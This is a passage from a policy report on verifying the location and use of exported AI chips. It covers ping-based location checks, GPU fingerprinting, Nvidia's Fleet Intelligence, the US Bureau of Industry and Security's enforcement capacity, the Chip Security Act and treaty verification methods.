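| CSIS | 100 to 500 landmark servers | $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year |

Over three years, the CSIS figures come to between $7.5 million and $38.5 million. Most of the difference from the first estimate probably comes from the number of servers. Both ends of the CSIS range work out at $25,000 per server per year. At that rate, $1 million would pay for 13 servers for three years, with almost nothing left for the firmware. Those servers might cover a few data-centre hubs where smuggling is most likely, but not the whole world.

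The estimates are not independent. Avellar and Grunewald repeat both CSIS figures and credit them to the IAPS paper, so the three documents agree partly because they share a source. Even the highest figure, $12.5 million a year, is small for this industry. Spread over a million exported chips, it comes to $12.50 per chip, while CSIS puts the cost of designing one leading AI chip at upwards of $500 million. The figures exclude exporters' work, such as audits and plans for handling incidents, and the cost of following up suspicious readings.

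Forecasts of the lead time also vary. Avellar and Grunewald include pings among the methods that could be in place in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates their feasibility as high but puts the lead time at two to four years. CSIS cites critics who say that major design changes to a chip take two to three years, far longer than the 180 days in the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location verification.

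Basic ping checks apparently need no new hardware, so the critics' figure matters less for them. Recent Nvidia chips already contain a secret key and can sign with it. Engineers built a prototype on Nvidia's H100, which was already on sale. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated its own version, which would reach customers as an optional software update. Nvidia's version became generally available in May 2026, about two years after the IAPS paper. A planner can use two years as a rough guide for a tool that runs on existing hardware, but a tool that needs a new chip will take longer.

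### Chips that do not answer

A ping can only reach a chip that is switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method cannot locate chips between export and installation, while they are in lorries and warehouses. A smuggler who diverts a shipment on the way does not have to fake a reply. CSIS adds that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, and that some data centres are kept offline for security reasons.

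A chip that stops responding is only weak evidence of smuggling, because honest owners also switch chips off. If honest owners have 5,000 chips switched off at a given time and another 500 are silent because they were smuggled, only one silent chip in eleven has been smuggled, and the system cannot distinguish it from the other ten.

It would help to require every chip to respond at least once a month. Owners could still leave chips idle for weeks, and a chip that missed the deadline would be worth investigating. The operator also needs a register of who has each chip and where it should be, and owners should have a duty to report sales, breakdowns and long periods offline. Without the register, nobody would notice that a chip had never responded. The software is simple, but it would be hard to get owners in many countries to keep the register accurate, and inspectors would still need to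 visit data centres that are deliberately offline.

### Copied keys and chip fingerprints

The timing shows that something holding the right key is nearby. If a smuggler copies the key out of a chip, a decoy in Kuala Lumpur can answer the pings while the chip runs in Shenzhen. The keys on Nvidia's chips belong to its confidential-computing features, which Nvidia does not claim can withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. Laboratories have tools that might extract the keys, including focused ion beams and laser microscopes. Each chip has a different key, so a smuggler would have to repeat the work for every chip, which gives some protection against large-scale theft.

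*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying a chip by its physical quirks. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip.) Its program makes many parts of a chip race to add one to a shared counter and records the order in which they finish. That order varies from chip to chip because no two chips are exactly alike. The program also takes a seed, a number that changes the timing of the race, so each seed produces a different fingerprint from the same chip. The manufacturer would record fingerprints for many seeds before selling the chip, and a landmark would later send one of the unused seeds as its challenge.

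To test this, Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 chips through a cloud provider and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. They used eight runs from every set of ten as the register and tried to match the other two to it. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. Using the better match from two runs raised this to 100 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval whose lower bound is 98.5 per cent.

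This result is promising, but the test was small. Telling 24 chips apart is much easier than telling a million apart, and Tee and Happel expect a larger population to need more fingerprints per chip. They have not yet shown that a fingerprint survives transport, ageing and changes in temperature. Building the register would also take time. Using one seed a week for five years would require 260 seeds, and with eight runs of 2.9 seconds for each seed, a factory would spend about 100 minutes on every chip.

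The program's 2.9-second running time causes a more serious difficulty. A landmark has to subtract the computing time to find the signal's travel time, and the extra round trip between Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen takes only about 25 milliseconds in fibre, less than 1 per cent of the run. A smuggler who made the program 1 per cent faster, for instance by running the chip above its normal speed (overclocking), could hide the whole extra trip. Tee and Happel recognise the general problem and name overclocking as one way to exploit it.

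The operator also can't rely on a slow fingerprint for identity and a fast signature for timing, because the chip in Shenzhen could compute the fingerprint while the decoy in Kuala Lumpur answered the ping with its copied key. A secure version needs a fingerprint that takes very little time to compute, or one whose running time nobody can shorten. The remaining obstacle here is a research problem, which more inspectors or a bigger budget for BIS would not solve.

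### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence, the largest system of this kind in use, started as a management tool. NVIDIA (2026) presented it in May as a way to monitor and optimise large numbers of chips, and it helps data centres find faults and idle hardware. ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*, a Russian trade report, describes its design. The customer installs a small program, or agent, on each server. The agent collects readings such as power use, temperature, memory errors and how busy each chip is, and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia has published the agent's code, so customers can check what it collects.

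A second part of the system handles attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about its firmware (the low-level software that controls it) and Nvidia's servers compare this with a list of approved versions. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the agent only reads data and supports three chip generations: Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Attestation is available only on the last two, so the location evidence is weaker for many of the chips already in data centres, such as the Hopper H100 and H200.

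TRT World reported an Nvidia official's explanation that the software would use communication delays to Nvidia's servers to approximate a chip's position. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), drawing on The Register, also lists network delay among the readings that the chip signs. But according to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will check locations in an audit. The check's reliability depends on who measures the delay. If Nvidia's server times a signed reply, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the agent measures the delay on the customer's machine and the chip then signs the number, the signature proves which chip sent the number but not that it is true.

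Fleet Intelligence cannot switch a chip off. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to install it. Nvidia has since used its commercial power over its customers to remove that choice for some of them. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in the region had to enrol to get official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November, the company went further and required AI cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips to use the software, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026).

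Nvidia's tracking software covers more than 100,000 chips. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Few of those chips are covered, since a smuggler has no reason to install the software. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes TechCrunch as saying that the software does not send data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips by itself. ServerNews describes the readings as going to Nvidia's cloud, so TechCrunch probably means that the customer controls who can see them. Tom's Hardware similarly notes that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer.

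Fleet Intelligence is therefore mainly a way for a cooperative owner to prove where its chips are. It can expose a smuggler only indirectly, when an auditor compares the chips a company bought with those the company can account for. Nvidia also plans to keep inspecting customers' sites, which fits CSET's advice to use both methods.

### Chips that never move

A company in China can use restricted chips without importing them by renting time on chips in another country over the internet. Even perfect location verification would not detect this, because the chips stay in their registered data centres and answer each ping on time. CSIS gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

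Under an American rule described in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters anywhere in the world have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 to supply advanced chips to certain data centres. The rule covers data centres that provide more than a set amount of remote computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries. To enforce it, officials have to learn who a data centre's customers are, who owns those customers and how much computing they use.

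## What chip tracking leaves to the export agency

The officials who would have to learn this are at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce. AI chips are only one of the bureau's many concerns. It licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, investigates violations, carries out tariff investigations and enforces a rule that keeps certain foreign software out of American cars. According to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025. Its investigations led to 65 convictions in the fiscal year, including some for sending guns to Mexico or aircraft parts to Venezuela.

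BIS relies on end-use checks, usually visits by an official, to find out whether goods stayed with the declared buyer. It completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment. Officers stationed at embassies and consulates made about 88 per cent of the checks. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, puts the number of enforcement officials abroad at 25. If the number was similar in 2025, each official averaged about 65 checks that year, covering all kinds of controlled goods.

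Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, gave that figure to a House committee in July 2026, when he asked for a much larger enforcement unit:

| | Fiscal 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

*BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists 290 more special agents and 57 other positions for generating leads and prosecuting cases. A House spending bill would provide the full $450 million that BIS requested for all its work, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*.

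An agency can get money much faster than it can add trained staff. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that BIS added 182 funded positions between 2013 and 2024, growing from 403 to 585. The request would add 370 positions to the enforcement unit alone in a single year.

### How many chips get through

Estimates of how many chips are smuggled vary more than fivefold. An April 2026 study by the research group Epoch AI, cited in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, estimated that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner cites a figure of over 450,000, which is towards the lower end of that range.

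This makes it hard to judge how well BIS is doing. If its investigators had traced 50,000 of those chips (an invented number), they would have found 17 per cent of the total on the low estimate and 3 per cent on the high one. Tracking could narrow the range even if it never led to a prosecution, because officials could compare the chips that companies bought with the chips that respond to tracking checks.

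Penalty totals are a poor measure of success because one large case can inflate them. The agency's cases produced about $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, but one settlement with the design-software company Cadence made up $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties. Indictment counts, which are less easily inflated by a single case, rose from 112 to 162.

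### Why more leads may not help

Kessler testified that enforcement officials have "more cases and leads than they can handle". He was asking for money, so he had a reason to stress this. But if he is right, a tool that only produces more leads will achieve very little.

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 leads a year and has enough staff to investigate 100. One lead in ten is true, but the agency can't tell in advance which ones are. These numbers are invented.

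| Change | Leads received | Leads investigated | Share of those that prove true | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 1,000 more leads of the same quality | 2,000 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Twice as many investigators | 1,000 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Better evidence about each lead | 1,000 | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Better evidence and twice as many investigators | 1,000 | 200 | 40% | 80 |

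The extra leads only lengthen the backlog. Better evidence lets the same staff find four times as many violations because they spend less time investigating innocent buyers. It may also shorten each investigation. If a signed record of where a chip was last week halves the work on a case, the same staff can take on twice as many cases.

Extra leads would help an agency that could pick out the promising ones, but BIS has had trouble doing this. In a 2026 audit of export controls on Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General found weaknesses in how BIS selected high-risk shipments for end-use checks and in how it completed enforcement actions. Better selection might raise the share of true leads without new technology in the chips.

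Whether tracking produces more leads or better ones depends on what the agency counts as a lead. In the earlier example of chips that stopped responding, only one in eleven had been smuggled. An agency that opened a file on every such chip would do no better than the table's starting point. It would have a much stronger lead if fifty chips at one site stopped responding on the same day, a week after the owner's only large customer closed.

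The wording of a reporting rule therefore matters. The Chip Security Act, the bill that would require location checks, directs Commerce to write such a rule. Under the committee text of March 2026 (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*), companies would have to report whenever a security mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. If companies tracked a million chips and one in a thousand failed the check each month for innocent reasons, BIS would receive 12,000 false reports a year. A longer grace period would remove many of these, but it would also give smugglers more time. Engineers can estimate how often chips fail the check for innocent reasons, but officials still have to choose how many false reports to accept in return for speed.

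### Evidence that reached senior officials

Four former Commerce officials told CBS News anonymously in November 2026 that their superiors had held up enforcement. One said that the agency's officers had found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia that had received Nvidia chips, and that directors took no action. Another said that Kessler insisted on seeing even the smallest decisions. The former officials also said that up to 50 skilled staff had left over 18 months, including experts on chips and on the diversion of goods.

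Companies on the Commerce Department's public Entity List need a special licence to obtain American goods, and the department usually refuses to grant one. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 142 names to the list in 2025. CBS found that BIS made the last of these additions on 9 October and then added no names for more than a year, the first gap of that length since 2008.

Commerce did not respond to CBS. It did defend its handling of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China. In the Departments of Commerce and Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), published on 16 November, the departments gave this account:

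- In 2024 Commerce opened an investigation after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for sales records.
- In June 2025 BIS agents and Singaporean officials visited the company and interviewed its chief executive.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The departments added that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration. A Commerce spokesman also said the department had followed proper procedure, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls.

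Commerce put Megaspeed and six companies linked to it on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the visit. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*, a Reuters story, reported that the United States had held off listing more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, because the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

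The gap in the list is public record, although the former officials may have grievances and outsiders cannot check what they say about particular sites. A shortage of investigators does not explain the gap well, because the same agency had listed 142 names earlier in 2025 and a listing does not require a conviction. A wish to protect relations with China is a better explanation, which would make the gap a case of what Holland calls forbearance. The leniency was selective, since prosecutors continued to bring charges.

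In the invented example, such a bottleneck would come after the investigators finish their work. If they prove 40 violations a year but their superiors decide only 15 cases, 15 violators face consequences. Better trackers and new agents would lengthen the queue for a decision. According to the political news service Legis1, members of both parties pressed Kessler about the stalled list at the July hearing, while he was asking for more staff. BIS may well have had too few investigators to follow its leads while also being slow to decide the cases they completed.

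### What held up the Chip Security Act

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, as Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). That July, trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In March 2026 the association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

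Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, later said that Nvidia had told him something different in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his interview with MIT Technology Review that November, in which he recalled that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Its decision on 30 November to make tracking compulsory for some cloud providers makes Foster's account easier to believe.

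The bill's prospects improved quickly that month, which the Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) linked to the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections and a scandal over ties between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee became the last leader to approve adding the bill to the annual defence bill. As of 4 December, Congress had not published the final text or voted on it, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

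Inventing a tool took up very little of the nearly 19 months between the bill's introduction and that approval. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says that a small team of general software engineers built the H100 prototype in a few weeks. Nvidia took longer to turn the idea into a product, but Fleet Intelligence was generally available by May 2026.

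The industry's objection about testing is harder to assess. It was right that nobody had tried such a system against real smugglers on a large scale. But its trade groups wanted validation at the scale of global deployment before any mandate, while opposing the deployment that would supply the proof. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls this a Catch-22. A smaller trial in 2025, in a few dozen data centres with a hired team trying to cheat, would have exposed real faults or weakened the objection. Research could have addressed this part of the delay, and a funder could have paid for the trial without waiting for Congress.

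According to Transformer, Nvidia feared that tracking would lose it the trust of foreign customers and therefore market share. A trial would not have removed that fear. The breakthrough in November followed an election and a scandal, and no technical result brought it about.

More delay will follow if the bill becomes law. The March text gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to require security mechanisms, up from 180 days in the original bill. Rehman, who has no legal background, assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadline. If the bill is enacted in December 2026, the first requirement could come as late as December 2027. Commerce would also have up to two years after enactment to assess stronger mechanisms, and then up to two more to require them if it chose, so the process could last until the end of 2030. Researchers could use those years to develop a chip fingerprint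 fast enough to combine with a ping. The first year is mostly for consultation and writing rules, and better technology would not shorten it much.

The March text would not guarantee pings either. It lets Commerce choose among software, firmware, hardware and physical mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, so an owner could clear away evidence before a visit. The central register of exported chips and their users would be optional, although tracking depends on it.

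### Investigators and trackers

CSIS argues that hardware mandates cannot replace investigators, while CSET's simulations found that pings detect more diverted chips per dollar than physical inspections do. They can both be right, because CSET counts detected chips and CSIS considers everything enforcement requires. A ping can show that a chip is not where its owner declared it to be, but an investigator has to find out who moved it, who paid and who knew. The device would not punish anyone by itself, either. CSIS notes that the draft Act does not require a kill switch and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process.

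Pings from tracked chips can do some of the routine work of the officers abroad. At the present pace, even 65 officers would make only about 4,200 checks a year across all controlled goods, and doubling the number of checks would mean doubling the staff again. Tracking gives the agents who build cases better evidence, but they are still needed to use it.

Chip tracking and enforcement also compete for money less than the dispute suggests. The highest published estimate for landmark servers is $12.5 million a year, 7 per cent of the $179 million increase that Kessler requested for enforcement, so a government that can afford the increase could pay for both.

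CSIS's warning matters most if a legislature treats tracking as a substitute for investigators. In the enforcement formula, suppose tracking raises the chance of detection from 0.2 to 0.8, but staff cuts lower the chance of action from 0.5 to 0.1. The chance of consequences then falls from 0.10 to 0.08, even though the agency detects four times as many violations. CSET's finding is a good reason to do routine checks by ping rather than by visit, provided the officers this frees investigate what the pings turn up.

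### The rule on remote access

On 16 November 2026, BIS announced its licensing rule for data centres that rent out computing. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the rule applies when suppliers know that a data centre will exceed a set limit for customers from Macau or from a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores almost 16,000, so the limit equals roughly 750 H100s.

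The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The rule can apply to chips already in place, because an operator may need a licence when it starts using them to supply significant computing power to a Chinese company (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

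A customer could try to stay below the limit by splitting its orders. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 500 H100s through each of ten companies registered in different countries. Each rental looks small and seems to have no connection with China, but the developer controls 5,000 chips. The rule partly addresses this by taking ultimate parent companies into account and adding up capacity across linked data centres. Officials still have to use company registers, payments and interviews to discover that the ten companies have one owner. Software that matches names and bank accounts across records could help them.

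Legal authority is also unsettled. The rule attaches conditions to the chips, whereas the proposed Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce regulate their rental, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. CBS News reported in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* that Nvidia now supports legislation that would give the new rules an explicit basis in federal law. Only Congress can supply that authority. With it, BIS could ask data centres for complete customer lists, but officials could not tell from those lists whether a rented chip was running a shopping site or training a frontier model.

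## Checking how companies and states use AI chips

A chip can be in its registered data centre and rented by an identified customer, yet still train a model that an agreement forbids, so inspectors need evidence of what the chip computes. For example, if a data centre may train only the models it declares, its operator could break that rule by describing a declared job falsely, running an undeclared job on chips the inspectors know about, or using chips they don't know about.

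### Three checks behind one rule

Inspectors can check a declared job by repeating parts of it. The operator saves copies of the model during training, along with the code and the data. The inspectors pick a random stretch of training between two copies, run it again on computers they trust and compare the results. They don't have to repeat much. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand, however many records there are. It is harder to catch an operator who forges a record that passes the rerun without having done the work. Baker and colleagues list tests for such forgeries among the unsolved problems.

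Accounting for the known chips works like an audit. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, or a million chip-days. The operator declares 600,000 chip-days for training a model and 400,000 for serving customers, which adds up to the correct total. But if inspectors estimate that the training needed only 450,000, the operator has to explain the other 150,000, which could have kept 1,500 chips running a secret job for the whole period. If the estimate is accurate only to within 10 per cent of the total, the operator could still hide the work of 1,000 chips within the margin of error.

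Neither check helps if the forbidden job runs in a building that nobody declared. Inspectors therefore also have to look for hidden data centres.

### Six kinds of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if fully developed, could do all these checks on its own.

| Layer | What inspectors would get | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
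| Security features in chips | Signed records of the code, data and models each chip ran | The operator has the chip and can attack it |
| Network taps | Copies or fingerprints of data moving between chips, or in and out of the site | The equipment is mostly untested for this use |
| Analog sensors | Power use, heat and other physical traces | Working out a chip's activity from outside is imprecise |
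| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Somebody has to be willing to come forward |
| Interviews | Contradictions and slips | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Information from human sources, intercepted messages and hacking | Other states can't easily check it |

Chips that keep their own records provide the clearest evidence of how they were used, because every other layer of checking relies on inference. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could then sign a record of each job. But hardware security has a poor history. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a component with a high security certification. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in finished hardware, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s would cost $120 billion.

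Network taps do not rely on the operator's chips. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, a device on the cables into and out of a data centre calculates a hash of the passing data, which is a short number that changes if the data changes. The inspectors receive only the hashes. They later choose some of them, and the operator has to produce the matching data inside a secure facility, where a program checks it against the declared job. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical fibres, so each side gets its own copy of the signal and can check the other's equipment without having to trust a processor the other made.

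Nobody has built the device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, but wouldn't directly stop the work. It also relies on guards and cameras to rule out any other connection. The largest remaining gap is that information could be hidden in the AI's ordinary outputs. In the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days.

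A chip's power draw varies with its work, so analog sensors can help check what the chip is doing. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson clamped a current probe to one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Kimpson fitted a detector only to permitted work, so it flags anything unfamiliar and needs no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

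This result is impressive, but the model had only 168 million parameters, and no operator tried to evade the detector. The method also needs a complete and genuine recording of the permitted work, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording. One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but if every chip in a 10,000-chip data centre produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 27,000 a day. They would need a way to combine readings from many chips before acting on any of them.

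The other three layers depend on people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its model GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to Gemini, so many people would be able to reveal a large secret project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the American financial regulator's whistleblower programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An agreement could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Interviews have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors question a facility's staff. Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's cooperation, though a third country may not believe what they report.

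These layers could start soonest, since they need little or no new technology. Harack agrees that they would be quick to set up but considers them too unreliable to support an agreement on their own. Devices placed around the chips might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. New features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's stock. The estimate of several months seems optimistic, because location software that needed no new hardware took about two years to go from a published proposal to a product, and precise verification might require a sensor or tap for every chip.

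Some of the six layers can also fail together, which makes their combined chance of detecting a violation lower than if they were independent. Three independent layers that each had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation would have an 87.5 per cent chance between them. But a state that confines a secret project to a few vetted and closely watched people weakens whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence all at once. AI systems that take over engineering work weaken the same three layers, because fewer people know what the project is doing.

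### Finding a hidden data centre

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be to escape outsiders' notice. It finds that large sites stand out mainly because of their cooling equipment. The last column of the table adds a rough estimate of how long each site would take to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit on training in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The estimate assumes that each chip can perform 1,000 trillion operations a second and that training uses 40 per cent of that capacity.

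| Size in H100 equivalents | Power | View from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | A large water-cooled plant, unusual for the size of building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 290 days |

Satellites can find most sites of 10,000 H100 equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide them. This threshold is based on one test, in which a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents would go undetected. So a state could break the treaty's training limit in a month at a site a tenth the size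 of the smallest that satellites can reliably find.

Sales records help limit how many chips could be hidden. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. If every new chip then went to a monitored site, states would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began.

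Better sensors might let satellites find smaller sites, but they are unlikely to help find one housed in a container that looks like any other. For those sites, inspectors would have to rely on sales records and people who know about them.

### Building the rule into the hardware

Hardware-enabled mechanisms could partly replace institutions in observing how companies and states use AI chips, and even in compelling them to follow rules. Metering, guarantees and licences deal with what chips do, whereas location checks deal with where they are.

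A meter counts the calculations a chip performs. The count doesn't show whether the chip trained a model or forecast the weather, but a low total rules out a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that H100s already have counters that could serve as meters. But they were built for debugging and firmware can access them, so they suit a cooperative data centre better than a hostile one.

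A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, adds a second processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world, in a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor monitors the chip's instructions and data, and can count operations, record hashes of the training data and certify that the chip did not do a particular thing. Opening the enclosure erases the secrets stored inside and can permanently disable the chip. The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. They have not yet established how much the extra processor would slow the chip.

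Licensing makes a chip's continued operation depend on permission:

1. The chip has an allowance of work, which falls as it computes.
2. Before the allowance runs out, the chip generates a new random number, which prevents replays as in a ping, and its owner sends this to the licensing authority.
3. If the authority is satisfied that the owner is following the rules, it signs a licence containing that number.
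4. The chip checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer built into it, and renews the allowance.
5. Without a valid licence, the chip slows down or stops. In one version it falls to 1 per cent of its normal speed.

One design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each controlling an essential part of it. Each block would use at most 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up at most about half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion. Chip space is therefore a minor obstacle compared with designing the blocks to resist attack and waiting for new chips to replace old ones.

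Governments have also considered simpler restrictions. In March 2026, The Business Times' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* described a draft American rule that would let some buyers go without a licence if they accepted software that stops their chips from joining a larger cluster and the exporter monitored the chips. Such limits may become less useful as developers learn to train models across distant sites. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections.

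### How soon the mechanisms could be ready

The same paper compares 20 mechanisms and sorts them by purpose and readiness. Monitoring shows what chips are doing, verification lets an outsider confirm a claim, and enforcement restricts or penalises a violator. The numbers below count entries in the paper's summary. Some mechanisms appear in more than one row because they have both simple and advanced versions.

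| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable now | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Near term | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Needs research and development | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Speculative | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Mechanisms usable now include cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring and export controls. A domestic regulator can use most of these because it has legal power over the companies involved. A treaty between rivals needs proof that doesn't depend on trusting the other side's companies. Physical inspection is the only verification method in the top row, and most other verification methods still need research.

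On-chip mechanisms may not be widespread before governments lose their leverage over chip production. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the mechanisms, followed by four years for the new chips to spread. Work that started at the end of 2026 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The paper suggests that governments could lose their leverage by about 2032 in a pessimistic case, or 2036 in an optimistic one, as more countries learn to make advanced chips and training spreads across more sites. These dates and ratings are one researcher's judgement, but they support the paper's advice to fund the missing mechanisms now and not to pass laws that assume they already exist.

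Harack sounds more hopeful, finding that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, though how soon depends on the kind of agreement. States could already verify an agreement to pool money and computers for a shared project. They could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but Harack expects they could after five years of serious effort. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to verify then.

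The two works largely agree about the present but differ on the next few years, mainly because the taxonomy's timetable is for new chips, while Harack also considers equipment that states could add to existing data centres. These network devices would record hashes of the data, and a neutral data centre would later check whether the original data complied with the rules. Both sides would help build and guard the neutral site, but neither could read the data inside. A similar approach uses attestation from protected areas inside the chips.

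In 2025 Harack called for research on the network devices, and Cankaya and colleagues published their design a year later. A working version would make the shorter timetable more believable. It would also have to withstand attacks by a state, and testing that takes longer than testing whether the device works.

### Separating research from the rest

Baker and colleagues list 14 open challenges and label each as hardware, computer science or organisational. These labels show what kind of expert a problem needs, but a planner also has to know which part of it a research grant could solve. The table below therefore uses this report's own division for some of the challenges.

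| Challenge | Research part | Institutional part |
|---|---|---|
| Compare network data with a declared job | Find methods that reveal a mismatch | Agree what data the taps may copy |
| Predict how much time and power a job needs | Model the chips and software accurately | Get operators to disclose their equipment |
| Produce taps and sensors | Design devices that both sides can inspect | Manufacture them and install them in data centres |
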